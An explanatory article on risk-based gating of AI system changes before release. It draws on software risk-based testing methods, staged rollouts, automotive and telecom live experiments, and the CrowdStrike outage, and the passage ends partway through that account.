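# Risk-based gating of AI system changes before full evaluation and release

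## What a release gate decides

A release gate is the point at which a developer decides whether a change to a deployed AI system goes out to everyone, goes to a few users first, waits for more tests, or stops. For example, a team that runs a customer-support assistant built on a language model might have three changes ready at once: a one-line edit to the assistant's standing instructions, a retrained version of the model, and a new permission that lets the assistant issue refunds without asking a clerk. The team has the staff and time to give only one of them a full evaluation, meaning all the tests and reviews that the developer or a regulator requires for a new system. The other two will get a quicker evaluation or wait.

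Software teams have long worked under this kind of shortage. *A taxonomy of risk-based testing* (Felderer and Schieferdecker, 2019) describes the common response, which is to estimate the risk of each failure from its likelihood and impact, then test more thoroughly where the risk is higher. It is harder to say whether the same reasoning can settle which AI changes may reach users before a full evaluation, because much of a language model's behavior comes from training, and nobody can look up the probability that it will fail.

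### What can change

People use AI systems, and a model is only one part of a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the difference with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A developer can alter any of the parts, and each alteration counts as a change:

- The weights, which are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shipped five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year, each with new training.
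- The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the developer of the Claude models uses it to supply current information and encourage certain behaviours, and revises it periodically.
- Settings, such as how much reasoning the model does before it answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers a switch of that default from high to medium in the company's coding assistant.
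- The harness, the ordinary code around a model that manages its prompts, memory and tools. Code that clears old reasoning out of an idle session belongs here.
- Tools and permissions. If the support assistant could already refund 100 dollars, raising the cap to 1,000 would alter no weights and no wording, only what a mistake costs.
- Stored material. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for AI agents, counts memory policies and the document collections a system searches among the things an update can touch.
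- The user group. An assistant that served employees well may meet quite different questions once the company opens it to the public, with every file unchanged.

Commey (2026) points out in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* that model providers update their products often, sometimes without a new version number. An application built on another company's model can therefore suddenly start behaving differently without any change passing through its own release gate.

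The retrained model is the hardest of the three changes to inspect because of how developers make it. They first pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples, which gives it broad knowledge, and then post-train it to shape how it behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps in post-training. The first is fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen and usually small set of examples, in this case ideal responses written by people or other models. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the importance OpenAI gives each one shapes the resulting behaviour.

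A model's behaviour is learned, so no line of code contains it. An engineer who compares the old weights with the new ones sees only that many numbers have changed, and someone has to run the model to find out what it now does.

A system prompt edit looks safer because anyone can read it, but its effect also depends on what the model learned. Commey tested five versions of a prompt on two small open models, using three kinds of task with 30 cases each. One task required answers with citations to supplied documents. Adding generic rules meant to raise quality to the user's prompt reduced one model's passes on that task from 26 of 30 to 9. Firmer instructions about output format improved both models at extracting structured data. Each set of 30 cases was expanded from a few handwritten ones, so the results can't be used to estimate how often prompt edits do damage, and Commey doesn't claim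 they can, but they do show that a short edit can have a large effect. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from a GPT-4o update that it had expected to be fairly subtle, and it now considers no launch "small".

### From offline evaluation to general release

Companies differ in the details, but a change usually moves through the following stages, with more people at risk as it goes.

| Stage | What it can detect | Who bears a failure |
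|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | Known faults; abilities the old version had and the new one lacks | Nobody outside the team |
| Expert testing | Odd tone, poor judgement, faults that no written test covers | The testers |
| Internal use | Trouble in everyday work | Employees |
| A/B test | Differences in what users do and prefer | A random sample of users |
| Staged rollout | Errors and slowdowns under real traffic | A small share of users, then a larger one |
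| General release | Rare faults and uses that nobody foresaw | All users |

An offline evaluation runs the system on stored or written prompts, with no live users. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* breaks it into tasks with defined success criteria, repeated trials of each task, and graders that score the attempts. Trials are repeated because a model's output varies from run to run. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time, so one success is weak evidence that customers can rely on it.

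The cost of an offline evaluation depends mostly on who or what does the grading. Drawing on earlier studies, Commey estimates that grading a thousand items costs roughly a cent and takes seconds with exact-match software, costs 10 to 50 dollars and takes hours with a second language model as judge, and costs more than 1,000 dollars and takes several days with people. Teams therefore keep tests of different sizes. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends running a quick suite of behavioural checks, which takes under five seconds in its example, alongside the larger end-to-end suites.

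Expert testing catches some of what the written tests leave out. At OpenAI, experienced staff talk with each new model at length before launch, in sessions it calls "vibe checks". OpenAI also runs safety evaluations, and a bad result blocks a launch. In the spring of 2025, these blocking tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release.

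In internal use, which software companies call dogfooding, employees use the change in their real work. The developer learns most when employees run the version that customers will get. Anthropic had relied partly on a different build of Claude Code, used for testing new features, and promised to move more of its staff onto the exact public build.

Some teams add a step here called shadow mode, in which the new version processes real requests but users see only the old version's answers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement for clinical and research software because it lets a team check accuracy and safety without risk to patients. Shadow mode doesn't show how people respond to the new answers. It also works better for systems that write text than for systems that act, because an agent's later steps depend on the effects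 of its earlier ones.

In an A/B test, randomly chosen users get the new version, the rest keep the old one, and the developer compares the groups. Because the assignment is random, the developer can attribute a difference between the groups to the change itself. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Anthropic says a statistically significant result takes days or weeks, and developers can often learn little from the figures about why the groups differ.

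A staged rollout releases the change to a small share of users and widens that share only while measurements stay acceptable. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a faulty version that fails on 20% of the requests it handles. If it handles all traffic, 20% of all requests fail; if it handles only 5%, the overall failure rate is 1%. Google calls the practice "effectively an A/B testing process". The two work in much the same way, but an A/B test helps a company choose between versions, while a staged rollout limits the damage from a version it has already chosen.

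When the measurements turn bad, the developer rolls back to the previous version. A rollback can take a while even when the decision is quick. In April 2025, OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o.

The scheme depends on a measurement that changes when something is wrong. In Google's example, the fault produces error codes, which a monitoring program can count within minutes. But a chatbot that confidently gives terrible advice still returns a normal response code, and the user may give the answer a thumbs-up.

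### The settings of a gate

A release gate can set how much testing a change gets, how many people receive it before testing ends, and who has to approve it. A team can make these decisions separately, though people often combine them by calling a gate strict or loose.

The amount of testing is the easiest of these to automate. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, built a gate for a marketing assistant and followed it through 38 evaluation runs on more than 20 internal releases. Each build had to reach fixed thresholds on five measures, including 80% of tasks completed and 95% of safety tests passed. The gate assigned PROMOTE to builds that met all five, HOLD to builds that narrowly missed, and ROLLBACK to builds that fell below 70% of any target. Engineers investigated builds marked HOLD. ROLLBACK here meant rejection before release.

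The gate rejected two builds, both for failing to cite evidence in their answers. It would have promoted both if Maiorano had left out that measure. Under the 70% rule, the automatic rejection threshold for safety is 66.5% (70% of the 95% target), so even a build that failed three safety tests in ten would go to engineers for review instead of being rejected automatically. One developer set these thresholds for one product, based on its own earlier results. The gate applied them to every build, whatever had changed in it, whereas a risk-based gate would set stricter requirements for riskier changes.

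*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* proposes stricter release rules for tools that can do serious damage and looser ones for assistants that can only read. These rules can set the number of early users as well as the number of tests. A new permission to issue refunds, for instance, could go to a dozen accounts for a month while testing continues.

Approval matters most when the evidence conflicts. A build that passes every automated check needs no approver, but someone has to decide what to do when the scores look good and an experienced tester is uneasy. OpenAI has since committed to explicitly approving model behaviour at each launch, and to blocking a launch on qualitative signals even when A/B results are favourable. It also matters who the approver works for. *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes how Google gives part of this work to launch coordination engineers, who work outside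 the product team and are rewarded for putting reliability first.

With these settings, the support team can do more than test one change and shelve the others. It might run the automated suite on the prompt edit and start a staged rollout the same afternoon, restrict the refund permission to a few accounts with a manager's approval, and keep the full evaluation for the retrained model. This plan assumes that the team already knows which change is the most dangerous.

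### Releasing before the evaluation is complete

The best argument for early release is that some faults appear only in real use. Test environments differ from live ones, and Google acknowledges that even a fully automated release process will miss some defects until real traffic arrives. The gap is wider for language models because users keep finding new purposes for them. OpenAI learned after releasing ChatGPT that many users had come to rely on it for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year earlier. Anyone writing an evaluation before that shift would have had little reason to test for this use.

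Requiring a full evaluation can delay urgent changes such as security patches, because an evaluation that includes human graders or outside experts takes days or longer. Delay also tends to make releases bigger. Google prefers small, frequent releases because each contains fewer changes, which makes a bad release easier to reverse. A team that limited itself to one fully evaluated release a quarter would bundle dozens of changes and then struggle to work out which of them had caused a problem.

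However, users bear the harm. One drawback of production monitoring, according to Anthropic, is that problems reach users before the developer knows about them. A small percentage of users can also be many people, since 5% of a service with 100 million users is five million.

Google's arithmetic also relies on damage being proportional to traffic. This is true of failed page loads, but much less so of an agent that deletes a customer's records or sends a confidential file to a stranger. A single failure of that kind may be unacceptable, and rolling back the software doesn't restore the records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, stresses that agents act directly on their surroundings and on the systems they connect to. It also points out that publishing a model's weights for anyone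 to download spreads the risks across borders irreversibly and lets users remove the safeguards fairly easily.

Other harm is slow and hard to see. A chatbot may reinforce a vulnerable person's delusions over weeks, long after a two-day rollout has reached everybody. The *Singapore Consensus* calls for real-world trials for effects on mental health, with a cautious, gradual rollout as in medicine. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* adds that a team should set its stopping criteria before a limited rollout begins. Participants in medical trials also agree to take part, which is usually not true of ordinary A/B tests. OpenAI's plan for an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try some models before launch, would provide that consent for at least some changes.

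## Ranking test scenarios by probability and impact

Risk-based testing puts the most testing where the estimated risk is highest. Ståle Amland published one of the first systematic versions in 2000, and the international software testing standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 now makes risk part of test planning.

A team starts by listing its risk items. Felderer and Schieferdecker define a risk item as anything of value under test, such as a requirement, a component or a fault. For each item the team estimates the probability of a failure (P) and its impact (I), meaning what the failure would cost or how severe it would be if it happened in use. Multiplying the two gives the risk value:

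R = P × I

The team then sorts the items by R and groups them into risk levels, often just low, medium and high.

These risk levels affect every phase of testing. During planning, the team assigns more time and better-qualified people to high-risk items. During test design, testers write cases for the ways these items could go wrong as well as for what the requirements describe. If a requirement says that customers can pay by card, a tester might add a case in which the connection drops just after the bank takes the money. During execution, the team tests the riskiest items first, so that if time runs out, the tests it skips are the least important ones. It also counts the critical failures it sees in high-impact items.

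A team can also use risk levels to decide when to stop testing. *A multiple case study on risk-based testing in industry* (Felderer and Ramler, 2014) describes a telecommunications company whose testers had to test every high-risk feature. They tested medium-risk features only as far as needed to reach the planned coverage, and low-risk features only if they had time left.

### The seven steps of SmartTesting

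SmartTesting is a process for turning risk estimates into a test plan, which Rudolf Ramler and Michael Felderer developed with industrial partners. Felderer, Großmann and Schieferdecker (2018), in *Recent Results on Classifying Risk-Based Testing Approaches*, describe its steps in this order:

1. Define the risk items. Most come from the functional structure of the software, and each has to match something the team can actually test, such as a feature or a module.
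2. Estimate the probability. The team chooses a scale and judges how likely each item is to contain a fault that could lead to a failure. Most ways of doing this rely on defect records from earlier releases or related projects.
3. Estimate the impact. The team judges what a defect would do to users and, eventually, to the company's business. Much of this information already exists, because people decide which functions are most valuable when they set the requirements.
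4. Compute the risk values. R = P × I gives one number per item.
5. Determine the risk levels. The team divides the range of values into levels, and every item in a level then gets the same intensity of testing.
6. Define the test strategy. For each level, the team chooses techniques and decides how far to take them. A high level might call for tests that exercise every branch of the code, a low one for tests of the basic use cases only.
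7. Refine the strategy. A general strategy doesn't explain how to test a particular component, so the team works out the details for each one.

At the fifth step, Felderer and colleagues recommend that teams treat probability and impact as separate dimensions, even though the fourth step merges them into one number. PRISMA, an older industrial method, keeps them separate with a risk matrix, a chart with probability along one side and impact along the other. *A Taxonomy to Assess and Tailor Risk-based Testing in Recent Testing Standards* (Großmann, Felderer and colleagues, 2019) explains that each of the matrix's four quadrants calls for its own test approach. A high-risk area might get more reviews, stricter criteria for finishing, or more experienced testers.

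### Where the numbers come from

In ordinary software, people estimate the probability of failure mostly from technical evidence. They consider a part more likely to fail if its code is complex, if developers change it often, or if it has had many defects. Users and business owners are better placed to judge impact because they know which functions they depend on.

Felderer and Ramler found both kinds of evidence in use in a study of three companies. One of them makes diagnostic equipment for the electrical power industry, with software of more than 2.5 million lines of code. A full round of regression testing, which checks that changes haven't broken existing functions, could take up to three months. Over the years the testers had learned what customers cared about, and they considered an inaccurate measurement worse than a crash, even one that lost unsaved data. These impact judgments changed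 little between releases, but the team had to revise the probabilities each time because it regarded software changes as the main source of problems. It built a tool that recorded which lines of code each test exercised, compared them with the lines developers had just changed, and suggested which tests to repeat.

The telecommunications company had a more formal model, which calculated probability (P) from factors such as code complexity and the use of third-party software, and impact (I) from factors such as usage and importance. It also included a time factor (T), based on change history and bug records, that reduced the probability as the software matured. The formula for risk was R = (P × T) × I. Software architects supplied the probability scores, staff who dealt with customer requirements supplied the impact scores, and test managers handled the time factor.

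These methods assume that failures can be traced to identifiable parts and that a part's history predicts whether it will fail again. For ordinary code, these assumptions are usually reasonable. A payment module deserves attention if it broke in the last three releases and a developer rewrote half of it yesterday. The equipment maker's tool works because an engineer can see which lines changed and which tests run them.

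The same reasoning applies to the harness around a language model, because the harness is ordinary code. It doesn't apply to the weights, because learned behaviour has no distinct part that an engineer could identify as suspect, and the old version's defect record may be a poor guide to the new version. Commey found that even a short prompt edit may damage behaviour that people wouldn't think to check.

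A team can avoid part of this problem by using scenarios instead of components as its risk items. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* applies a risk-based approach to language-model features in clinical and research settings, where people can often describe the consequences of a wrong answer quite precisely. Impact can therefore still be estimated fairly well for learned behaviour. Probability is harder to estimate because most of the usual evidence is missing, so the team has to rely on test runs, experience with similar models, or judgment.

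### An invented example: a pharmacy's chat assistant

Suppose a pharmacy runs a chat assistant on a language model, and its team wants to rank three possible failures before an update. The assistant might give the wrong opening hours, fail to take a payment, or tell a customer the wrong dose of a medicine. The team scores each failure's probability and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. The table also gives the real quantities behind the scores, which the team wouldn't normally know. All the numbers are invented.

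| Failure | P score | I score | P × I | Probability in the first month | Cost in dollars | Expected loss in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong opening hours | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Failed payment | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Wrong dose | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

The team's scores rank payments first for testing and doses second. Ranking by expected loss, which is the real probability times the real cost, puts doses first by a factor of ten.

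The scores are only ordinal, so they rank levels without measuring the distances between them. Felderer and colleagues write that qualitative risk values "can only be sorted and compared". Writing "5" in place of "very severe" doesn't change this. In the example, the step from impact 4 to impact 5 multiplies the cost by 1,000 but the score by only 1.25. The ranking also depends on how the team numbers its levels. If the team had numbered the top impact level 10 instead of 5 and changed nothing else, the wrong dose would score 10 and rank first. Both numberings put the levels in the same order, so neither is more correct.

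Adding the pharmacy's scores gives 5, 6 and 6, so payments and doses tie. Each step on such a scale often stands for several times more harm, which makes the scores a little like logarithms, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. With true base-10 logarithms, the three failures would come out at 0, 1 and 2, in the right order. But the pharmacy's scale squeezes a 100,000-fold range of costs into four uneven steps, and no arithmetic on the scores can recover the information lost when the team assigned them.

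Now suppose the update makes a wrong dose ten times more likely, raising its probability from 0.0001 to 0.001. The expected loss rises from 100 dollars to 1,000, but both probabilities may count as "very unlikely" on the five-point scale. The score then stays at 5, and payments stay at the top of the list. If somebody raises the probability score to 2, the wrong dose scores 10 and correctly ranks above a failed payment, which scores 8. The scores are still close, even though the expected losses differ by a factor of 100. The team may also have little chance of noticing the increase, because a test with a few hundred conversations would probably contain no wrong dose at either rate.

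Real quantities have an advantage here even when they are rough. A wrong dose carries a larger expected loss than a failed payment as long as its probability is above 1 in 100,000, so the team can rank the two correctly without knowing the exact figure. But a release gate needs more than the order. Suppose the pharmacy held back any update that introduced a failure with an expected loss above 200 dollars. An update that could cause a wrong dose would pass if the probability were estimated at 0.0001 and fail if it were estimated at 0.001, so a tenfold error that left the ranking unchanged could reverse the release decision.

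Calculating expected loss also requires assigning a monetary value to a patient's injury, which many teams are understandably reluctant to do. They can instead keep the ordinal scores without multiplying them. With a risk matrix, the pharmacy could give any failure with an impact score of 5 the most thorough testing, whatever its probability score. This rule is crude and will sometimes waste effort on unlikely failures, but it prevents a low guess about probability from offsetting a severe impact.

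### Whether it finds serious defects earlier

People who use risk-based testing generally think that it finds critical defects earlier. Felderer and Ramler studied three companies through project documents, data from their software tools and interviews with managers. One benefit they list is that testers aim at the most critical defects from the start, which raises the chance of finding these early and should shorten the time a team needs to stabilise a release. However, the list includes benefits that the companies only expected as well as ones they had achieved. Felderer and Ramler also had too little quantitative data for a statistical analysis, and they chose the cases from their own industrial collaborations. Because of these limits, their study is only weak evidence of how well the method works, though it is good evidence of how companies use it.

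More direct evidence comes from a study by Carrozza, Pietrantuono and Russo, summarised by Felderer and Schieferdecker, of a surveillance system for ports and coasts. They estimated how many defects remained in each component from the number already found, and kept moving testers' effort to the component where it would reduce that number most. With the same total effort, this found more defects than dividing the effort equally or by component size. The method did not weigh how serious the defects were, so the result supports the probability half of the formula but has little bearing on the impact half.

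Yoon and Choi tested ways to rank individual test cases, using several versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Their simpler strategy weights each test case by the sum of the risk values it covers. A second strategy also considers how well each test reveals faults, which they measured by planting faults and checking which tests caught them. According to Felderer and colleagues, the approach performed well against an earlier prioritisation method. The risk values came from an existing expert assessment of a safety-critical system, and a team with a new chat assistant won't have an assessment like that.

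All of these studies concern conventional software faults. Their evidence for the method is encouraging but limited, and it may not apply to a retrained model, for which the team has much less information for estimating P.

The evidence on whether the method saves time and money is mixed as well. VALU3S's *Risk-based testing*, a guide from a European project on checking automated systems, lists reduced testing time and budget among the benefits. The companies in Felderer and Ramler's cases didn't see the method as a way to test less, and usually wrote additional tests after listing the risks. The equipment maker did save time on small maintenance releases, because it could skip the full regression test. A team that adopts risk-based gating to speed up releases should probably expect the savings to come from its smaller changes.

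### The objection that scores are subjective

A probability score often records only someone's impression. In the third company Felderer and Ramler studied, which built a web application, experts rated probability and impact on five-point scales, and the project manager multiplied the ratings and kept the results in a spreadsheet. Other teams might have produced a different ranking from the same facts. Felderer and colleagues acknowledge that information about threats is often imprecise, and that estimates then rest on expert judgment alone and are highly uncertain.

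In PRISMA, several stakeholders score the risk factors and then meet to settle their differences. This works well when each person knows something the others don't. For example, a pharmacist may know that a certain dosing question comes up every day. It works much less well when nobody has relevant experience. Five people who have never seen the assistant give a wrong dose may all score the probability of that error as 1, but their agreement is little evidence that the score is right.

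Hettiarachchi, Do and Choi tried to take some of the judgment out with fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true. A requirement can count as "heavily modified" to a degree of 0.7, so nobody has to decide on a firm yes or no. Großmann and colleagues describe the method in four steps:

1. Collect four indicators for each requirement. Its complexity and size come from the code and the documents, while the fuzzy system rates how much it has changed and how exposed it is to security threats.
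2. Take a weighted average of the indicators to get a risk value for the requirement.
3. Multiply these values by severity and add them up for each risk item.
4. Put the requirements and their test cases in order.

The method always gives the same ranking for the same inputs, which is an advantage over ranking scenarios in a meeting. But people still choose the indicators, the fuzzy rules and the comparisons that set the weights, so they make the judgments earlier and the method applies them consistently. Three of the four indicators describe the requirement itself, which may not change when a developer retrains the model behind it.

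The most convincing reply, at least for failures that tests can reveal, is that the first scores are only a starting point, which a team can revise as results come in. If the pharmacy's first ten payment tests turn up four faults, the team should raise the probability score and test payments more thoroughly. If a hundred varied tests turn up none, it can lower the score and move on. A guide from the European standards body ETSI recommends adjusting likelihood estimates this way after security tests. These adjustments would help the pharmacy with payments and opening hours, but hardly at all with doses, because the team would expect clean dose results whether its estimate was right or ten times too low.

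RACOMAT, a risk management tool that Großmann and colleagues also describe, deals with ignorance more directly by letting testers prioritize untested elements that have the greatest effect on overall risk or the most uncertain likelihood estimates. It also calculates risk as expected cost per period of time, which avoids arithmetic on ordinal scores. The attention to uncertainty seems especially useful for AI changes. Under R = P × I, a guess of "very unlikely" lowers an item's priority as much as a well-supported estimate would. A team that also ranks by uncertainty would test the dose questions because it knows so little about them.

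### From test priorities to release decisions

Risk-based testing was designed to direct testers' effort, and none of the three companies in Felderer and Ramler's study had clearly gone further and used it to decide what to release. At the telecommunications company, the process manager had wanted test reports to show how much risk remained after each round of testing, so that the company could release a product once that risk was low enough. The manager who approved releases didn't ask for this information, and instead looked at how important each feature was to the customer and how severe its known defects were.

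Remaining risk, unlike a known defect, is an estimate that depends on what the team thought to include. VALU3S notes that ranking tests by risk can reduce the remaining risk, but testing is still incomplete. Suppose a pharmacy lists three possible failures of its updated assistant, and advising customers to stop taking a prescribed medicine isn't one of them. The team then has no score for that failure and no test designed to find it.

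## Live experiments limited to low-risk software

A team can't score a failure that nobody listed, but it can limit live experiments to software whose failure would do little harm. Carmakers have strong reasons to do this, because a fault may injure someone and software fixes are slow. In *An architecture for enabling A/B experiments in automotive embedded software*, Liu, Bosch and colleagues (2021) describe a way to run A/B tests in cars and a trial of it on an energy-management function. They call the carmaker "company A", but two of them worked at Volvo Cars.

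### How an experiment reaches the car

The energy-management function depends on six of the car's small computers, most of them supplied by other companies. To change its code in the usual way, the suppliers rebuild the software for all six and the carmaker loads it into each car by hand, which takes between three months and a year. Liu and colleagues avoid most of this delay by making the function adjustable before its release:

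1. Engineers write the function so that a list of parameters determines how it behaves. They give it a local set of parameters, with default values stored in the car, and a cloud set, which they leave blank. They also decide which signals the car will measure.
2. The company releases the function through its normal process, so every car gets it.
3. When a driver switches on the car, the car sends its vehicle identification number to a server.
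4. The server looks for the number on a list of eligible cars. A car that isn't on the list gets no reply and keeps its local values.
5. Eligible cars belong to either a control group or a treatment group. Control cars use the local values, and treatment cars fill in the cloud set with values from the server. A car accepts only parameters whose names are already in its software.
6. The cars send their measurements to the server at intervals during each trip, and the developers adjust the values, rearrange the groups or end the experiment.
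7. When the experiment ends, the link to the server closes and the cars return automatically to their local values.

After the second step, developers can try new values without waiting for the company's next release. They need a new release only to add a parameter.

The carmaker ran this system on 50 company cars for 18 months and measured 58 signals. Together the cars covered more than 18,000 km a week, and drivers used over 80% of them every day. The trial is good evidence that a carmaker can run such a system for a long time, but Liu and colleagues don't report whether the new values saved any energy.

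### Comparing two groups of 14 cars

A web company can randomly assign millions of users to two groups and expect the groups to be much alike. With a few dozen cars, one group might by chance contain most of the motorway commuters, and the effect of their driving could be mistaken for an effect of the software. Liu, Issa Mattos and colleagues (2021), in *Size matters?*, dealt with this problem in a fleet of 28 cars of the same model, which employees of a carmaker used as their main family cars.

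For 20 weeks, all 28 cars ran on the old settings while the researchers recorded more than 13,000 trips. From these records they picked six features of how people used each car, all of them correlated with the quantity that the new software was meant to reduce. Engineers who had developed the software checked the choice. The researchers then formed the groups by computer:

1. Split the cars at random into two groups of 14.
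2. Estimate each car's propensity score, which is the probability, judging only by its six features, that it belongs to the treatment group. If the features gave no clue, every score would be 0.5.
3. Pair each control car with a treatment car that has a similar score, and add up the differences between the pairs.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and keep the split with the smallest total.

In the chosen split, every score lay between 0.45 and 0.56, so the groups were closely balanced on those six features. The treatment cars then ran on the new settings for two weeks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the target quantity was 0.18 lower in the treatment group than in the control group. When the researchers compared the same cars before and after the change, they found a drop of 0.13, and the measurements varied more. One short experiment is weak evidence for the software, and Liu and colleagues present it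 mainly as a demonstration of the grouping method. They acknowledge that the method balances only what they measured, and they could not reliably tell, for example, when two people shared a car.

A live experiment on fourteen cars can detect a shift in an average, but it would almost certainly miss a fault that affects one car in 10,000. The carmaker had already dealt with safety by testing and validating the software through its standard process, so it didn't rely on the experiment to find such faults. It used the experiment to learn how well the software worked on real roads.

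### What made the experiments tolerable

In the pharmacy example, a tenfold error in the probability of a wrong dose could reverse the release decision. The car experiments are much less sensitive to such errors because their design limits the harm from a bad setting. Suppose a bad setting made half of the 50 cars use 10% more energy for a week. If the cars normally used 200 watt-hours per kilometre, which is plausible for an electric car, the waste would be about 180 kilowatt-hours, or two or three full charges of a large battery. The carmaker could accept that loss even if it were certain to happen.

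This reasoning works only if wasted energy is the worst that can happen. The design makes that more likely by restricting what a new value can affect. The code stays the same, and engineers know in advance which parameters the server can set. But fixing the list of parameters doesn't limit their values, and Liu and colleagues don't describe any upper or lower bounds. A careful team would add bounds and test the function at both ends of each range.

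Liu and colleagues also say that no version in an A/B test may obstruct requirements for road safety or legal compliance. They don't claim that energy management is fully separate from the car's safety functions, and the fact that it depends on six computers suggests that somebody should check. Liu (2022) adds in *Online experimentation in automotive software engineering* that experimental versions go through the same testing pipeline as other automotive software, so the low-risk label didn't exempt them from testing.

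If a new setting goes wrong, the car can return to the local values it already stores, without downloading anything. It returns to them in the same way after a decision to stop or a lost connection. Drivers could also interrupt the cloud connection themselves, and the experimenters recorded how often they did. Liu and colleagues recommend using the old version as a fallback once it has been thoroughly tested and validated.

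A language model developer can copy much of this arrangement by keeping the old version running, limiting the new one to a few users and not letting it take actions. Bounding the new version's behaviour is much harder because that behaviour is learned. For example, a reasoning-effort setting may have only three values, but changing it could alter the model's answers on any subject.

### Limits of remote tuning

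The restrictions that make the experiments safe also limit what they can test. Liu and colleagues admit that their system can fine-tune a function but can't test a completely new concept, which would need new code. The riskiest and most interesting changes therefore still have to go through the slow release process.

Parameters also affect one another. Liu gives the example of a feature that warms the battery before a trip. Aggressive heating gets the battery to its ideal temperature sooner and may extend its life, but it can also use more energy, lengthen charging and make the cabin uncomfortable. A team that measured only battery life would call the experiment a success. These effects are harder to assess when several experiments run at once, and Liu and colleagues recommend that a company agree on central performance measures before running experiments this way.

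Functions that have to respond within milliseconds also can't depend on a mobile connection to a server. Liu and colleagues suggest storing both versions in the car and using the cloud only to switch between them, but developers would then no longer be able to send new values. The 50-car trial didn't test this proposal.

### Restrictions in other vehicles and in phone networks

Other vehicle companies were interested in live experiments but cautious. For *The Automotive Take on Continuous Experimentation*, Giaimo, Andrade and Berger (2019) held workshops with 14 people at two carmakers, a parts supplier and a start-up developing a driverless electric vehicle. Participants at all four companies expected to get new software to customers faster, but they also named regulation and validation against safety standards as obstacles. Only the start-up's staff raised the need for a fallback plan,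 because their vehicle would have no occupant to take over if the software failed. Participants were describing expectations, so the workshops don't show how any of the companies would run an experiment.

Giaimo and Berger built a working prototype in a truck that a logistics company used every day on public roads. *Continuous Experimentation for Automotive Software* (Giaimo and Berger, 2020) describes the prototype's three software modules. One stood in for the truck's production software, another ran the experiment, and a supervisor module monitored both. The experimental module tried out object detectors, which are learned models that identify road users and other items in camera images. It received live video but couldn't send commands to the truck, so its output went into a log for later analysis. This is much like shadow mode. Giaimo and Berger also cite a Tesla representative who had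 described a similar practice of installing "inert" features in vehicles.

The supervisor compared each module's performance and use of computing power with thresholds the researchers had set in advance. If an experiment used too much computing power, the supervisor could signal it to slow down or stop. It couldn't check whether a detector had misclassified a cyclist as a signpost. The safeguard against that error was that the detector didn't control the truck. One experimental detector was more accurate than the stand-in for the production software, which shows that a team can get useful information about a learned component without letting it act.

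Giaimo and Berger did this with one research truck and more powerful computers than ordinary vehicles carry. They expect commercial versions to need stricter coding standards and emergency stops, unless a company can prove that its experiments do not affect the vehicle's behaviour.

Ericsson, which supplies equipment and software to mobile phone operators, goes further and experiments on systems that people depend on. Issa Mattos, Dakkak and colleagues (2023), in *The HURRIER process for experimentation in business-to-business mission-critical systems*, report that Ericsson's teams run more than a thousand field experiments a year. In one project, Ericsson rewrote a framework that 4G networks need to work properly. The framework interacts with over 20 other functions and more than 5,000 configurations of phones and other devices, far too many combinations to reproduce in a laboratory. Ericsson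 started with a single operator and let the new framework do more at each stage.

| Stage | What limited the harm | What the stage was good for |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests at Ericsson and the operator | No live traffic | Checking the main uses |
| Passive launch | The new framework processed live traffic, but its output had no effect | Finding unusual cases that the laboratories had missed |
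| Restricted launch | The new framework was active only during maintenance hours, for one week | Finding a fault that no existing internal test could identify |
| Gradual rollout | The operator changed one group of equipment at a time | Measuring each group before changing the next |

The fault that appeared during maintenance hours is a strong argument for live trials, because more work with the existing tests would not have found it. But Ericsson ran that trial only after two earlier stages, and at a time of day when few people use the network.

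Ericsson's teams usually skip extensive laboratory tests for changes to settings if the new values stay within a range that the company has already validated. Operators approve each deployment and often don't want automatic software rollbacks, because they prefer to control every modification themselves.

Issa Mattos and colleagues assembled the HURRIER process from the practices of several teams, many of which used only some of the steps and none of which necessarily used them all. They recommend lengthy internal validation for critical features, but no more laboratory work than is needed to guarantee safety and basic functions. Their evidence comes from interviews and documents at a single company, where one of the authors works, and they don't compare failure rates with and without the process.

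### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The American security company CrowdStrike shows the risk of treating a whole class of changes too lightly. Its Falcon sensor is a program that watches customers' computers for attacks. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways. It released new versions of the program, including the sensor's machine-learning models, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and it let customers stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out files from the cloud, in what it calls Rapid Response Content, with patterns that help the sensor recognise new kinds of attack. These files needed no new version of the program and didn't go through the same stages, even though the program in the kernel had to read them.

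CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a mistake in a February 2024 version of the program. The definition for one type of content listed 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20. Nothing went wrong at first because every test and early file had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never had to look up the missing value.

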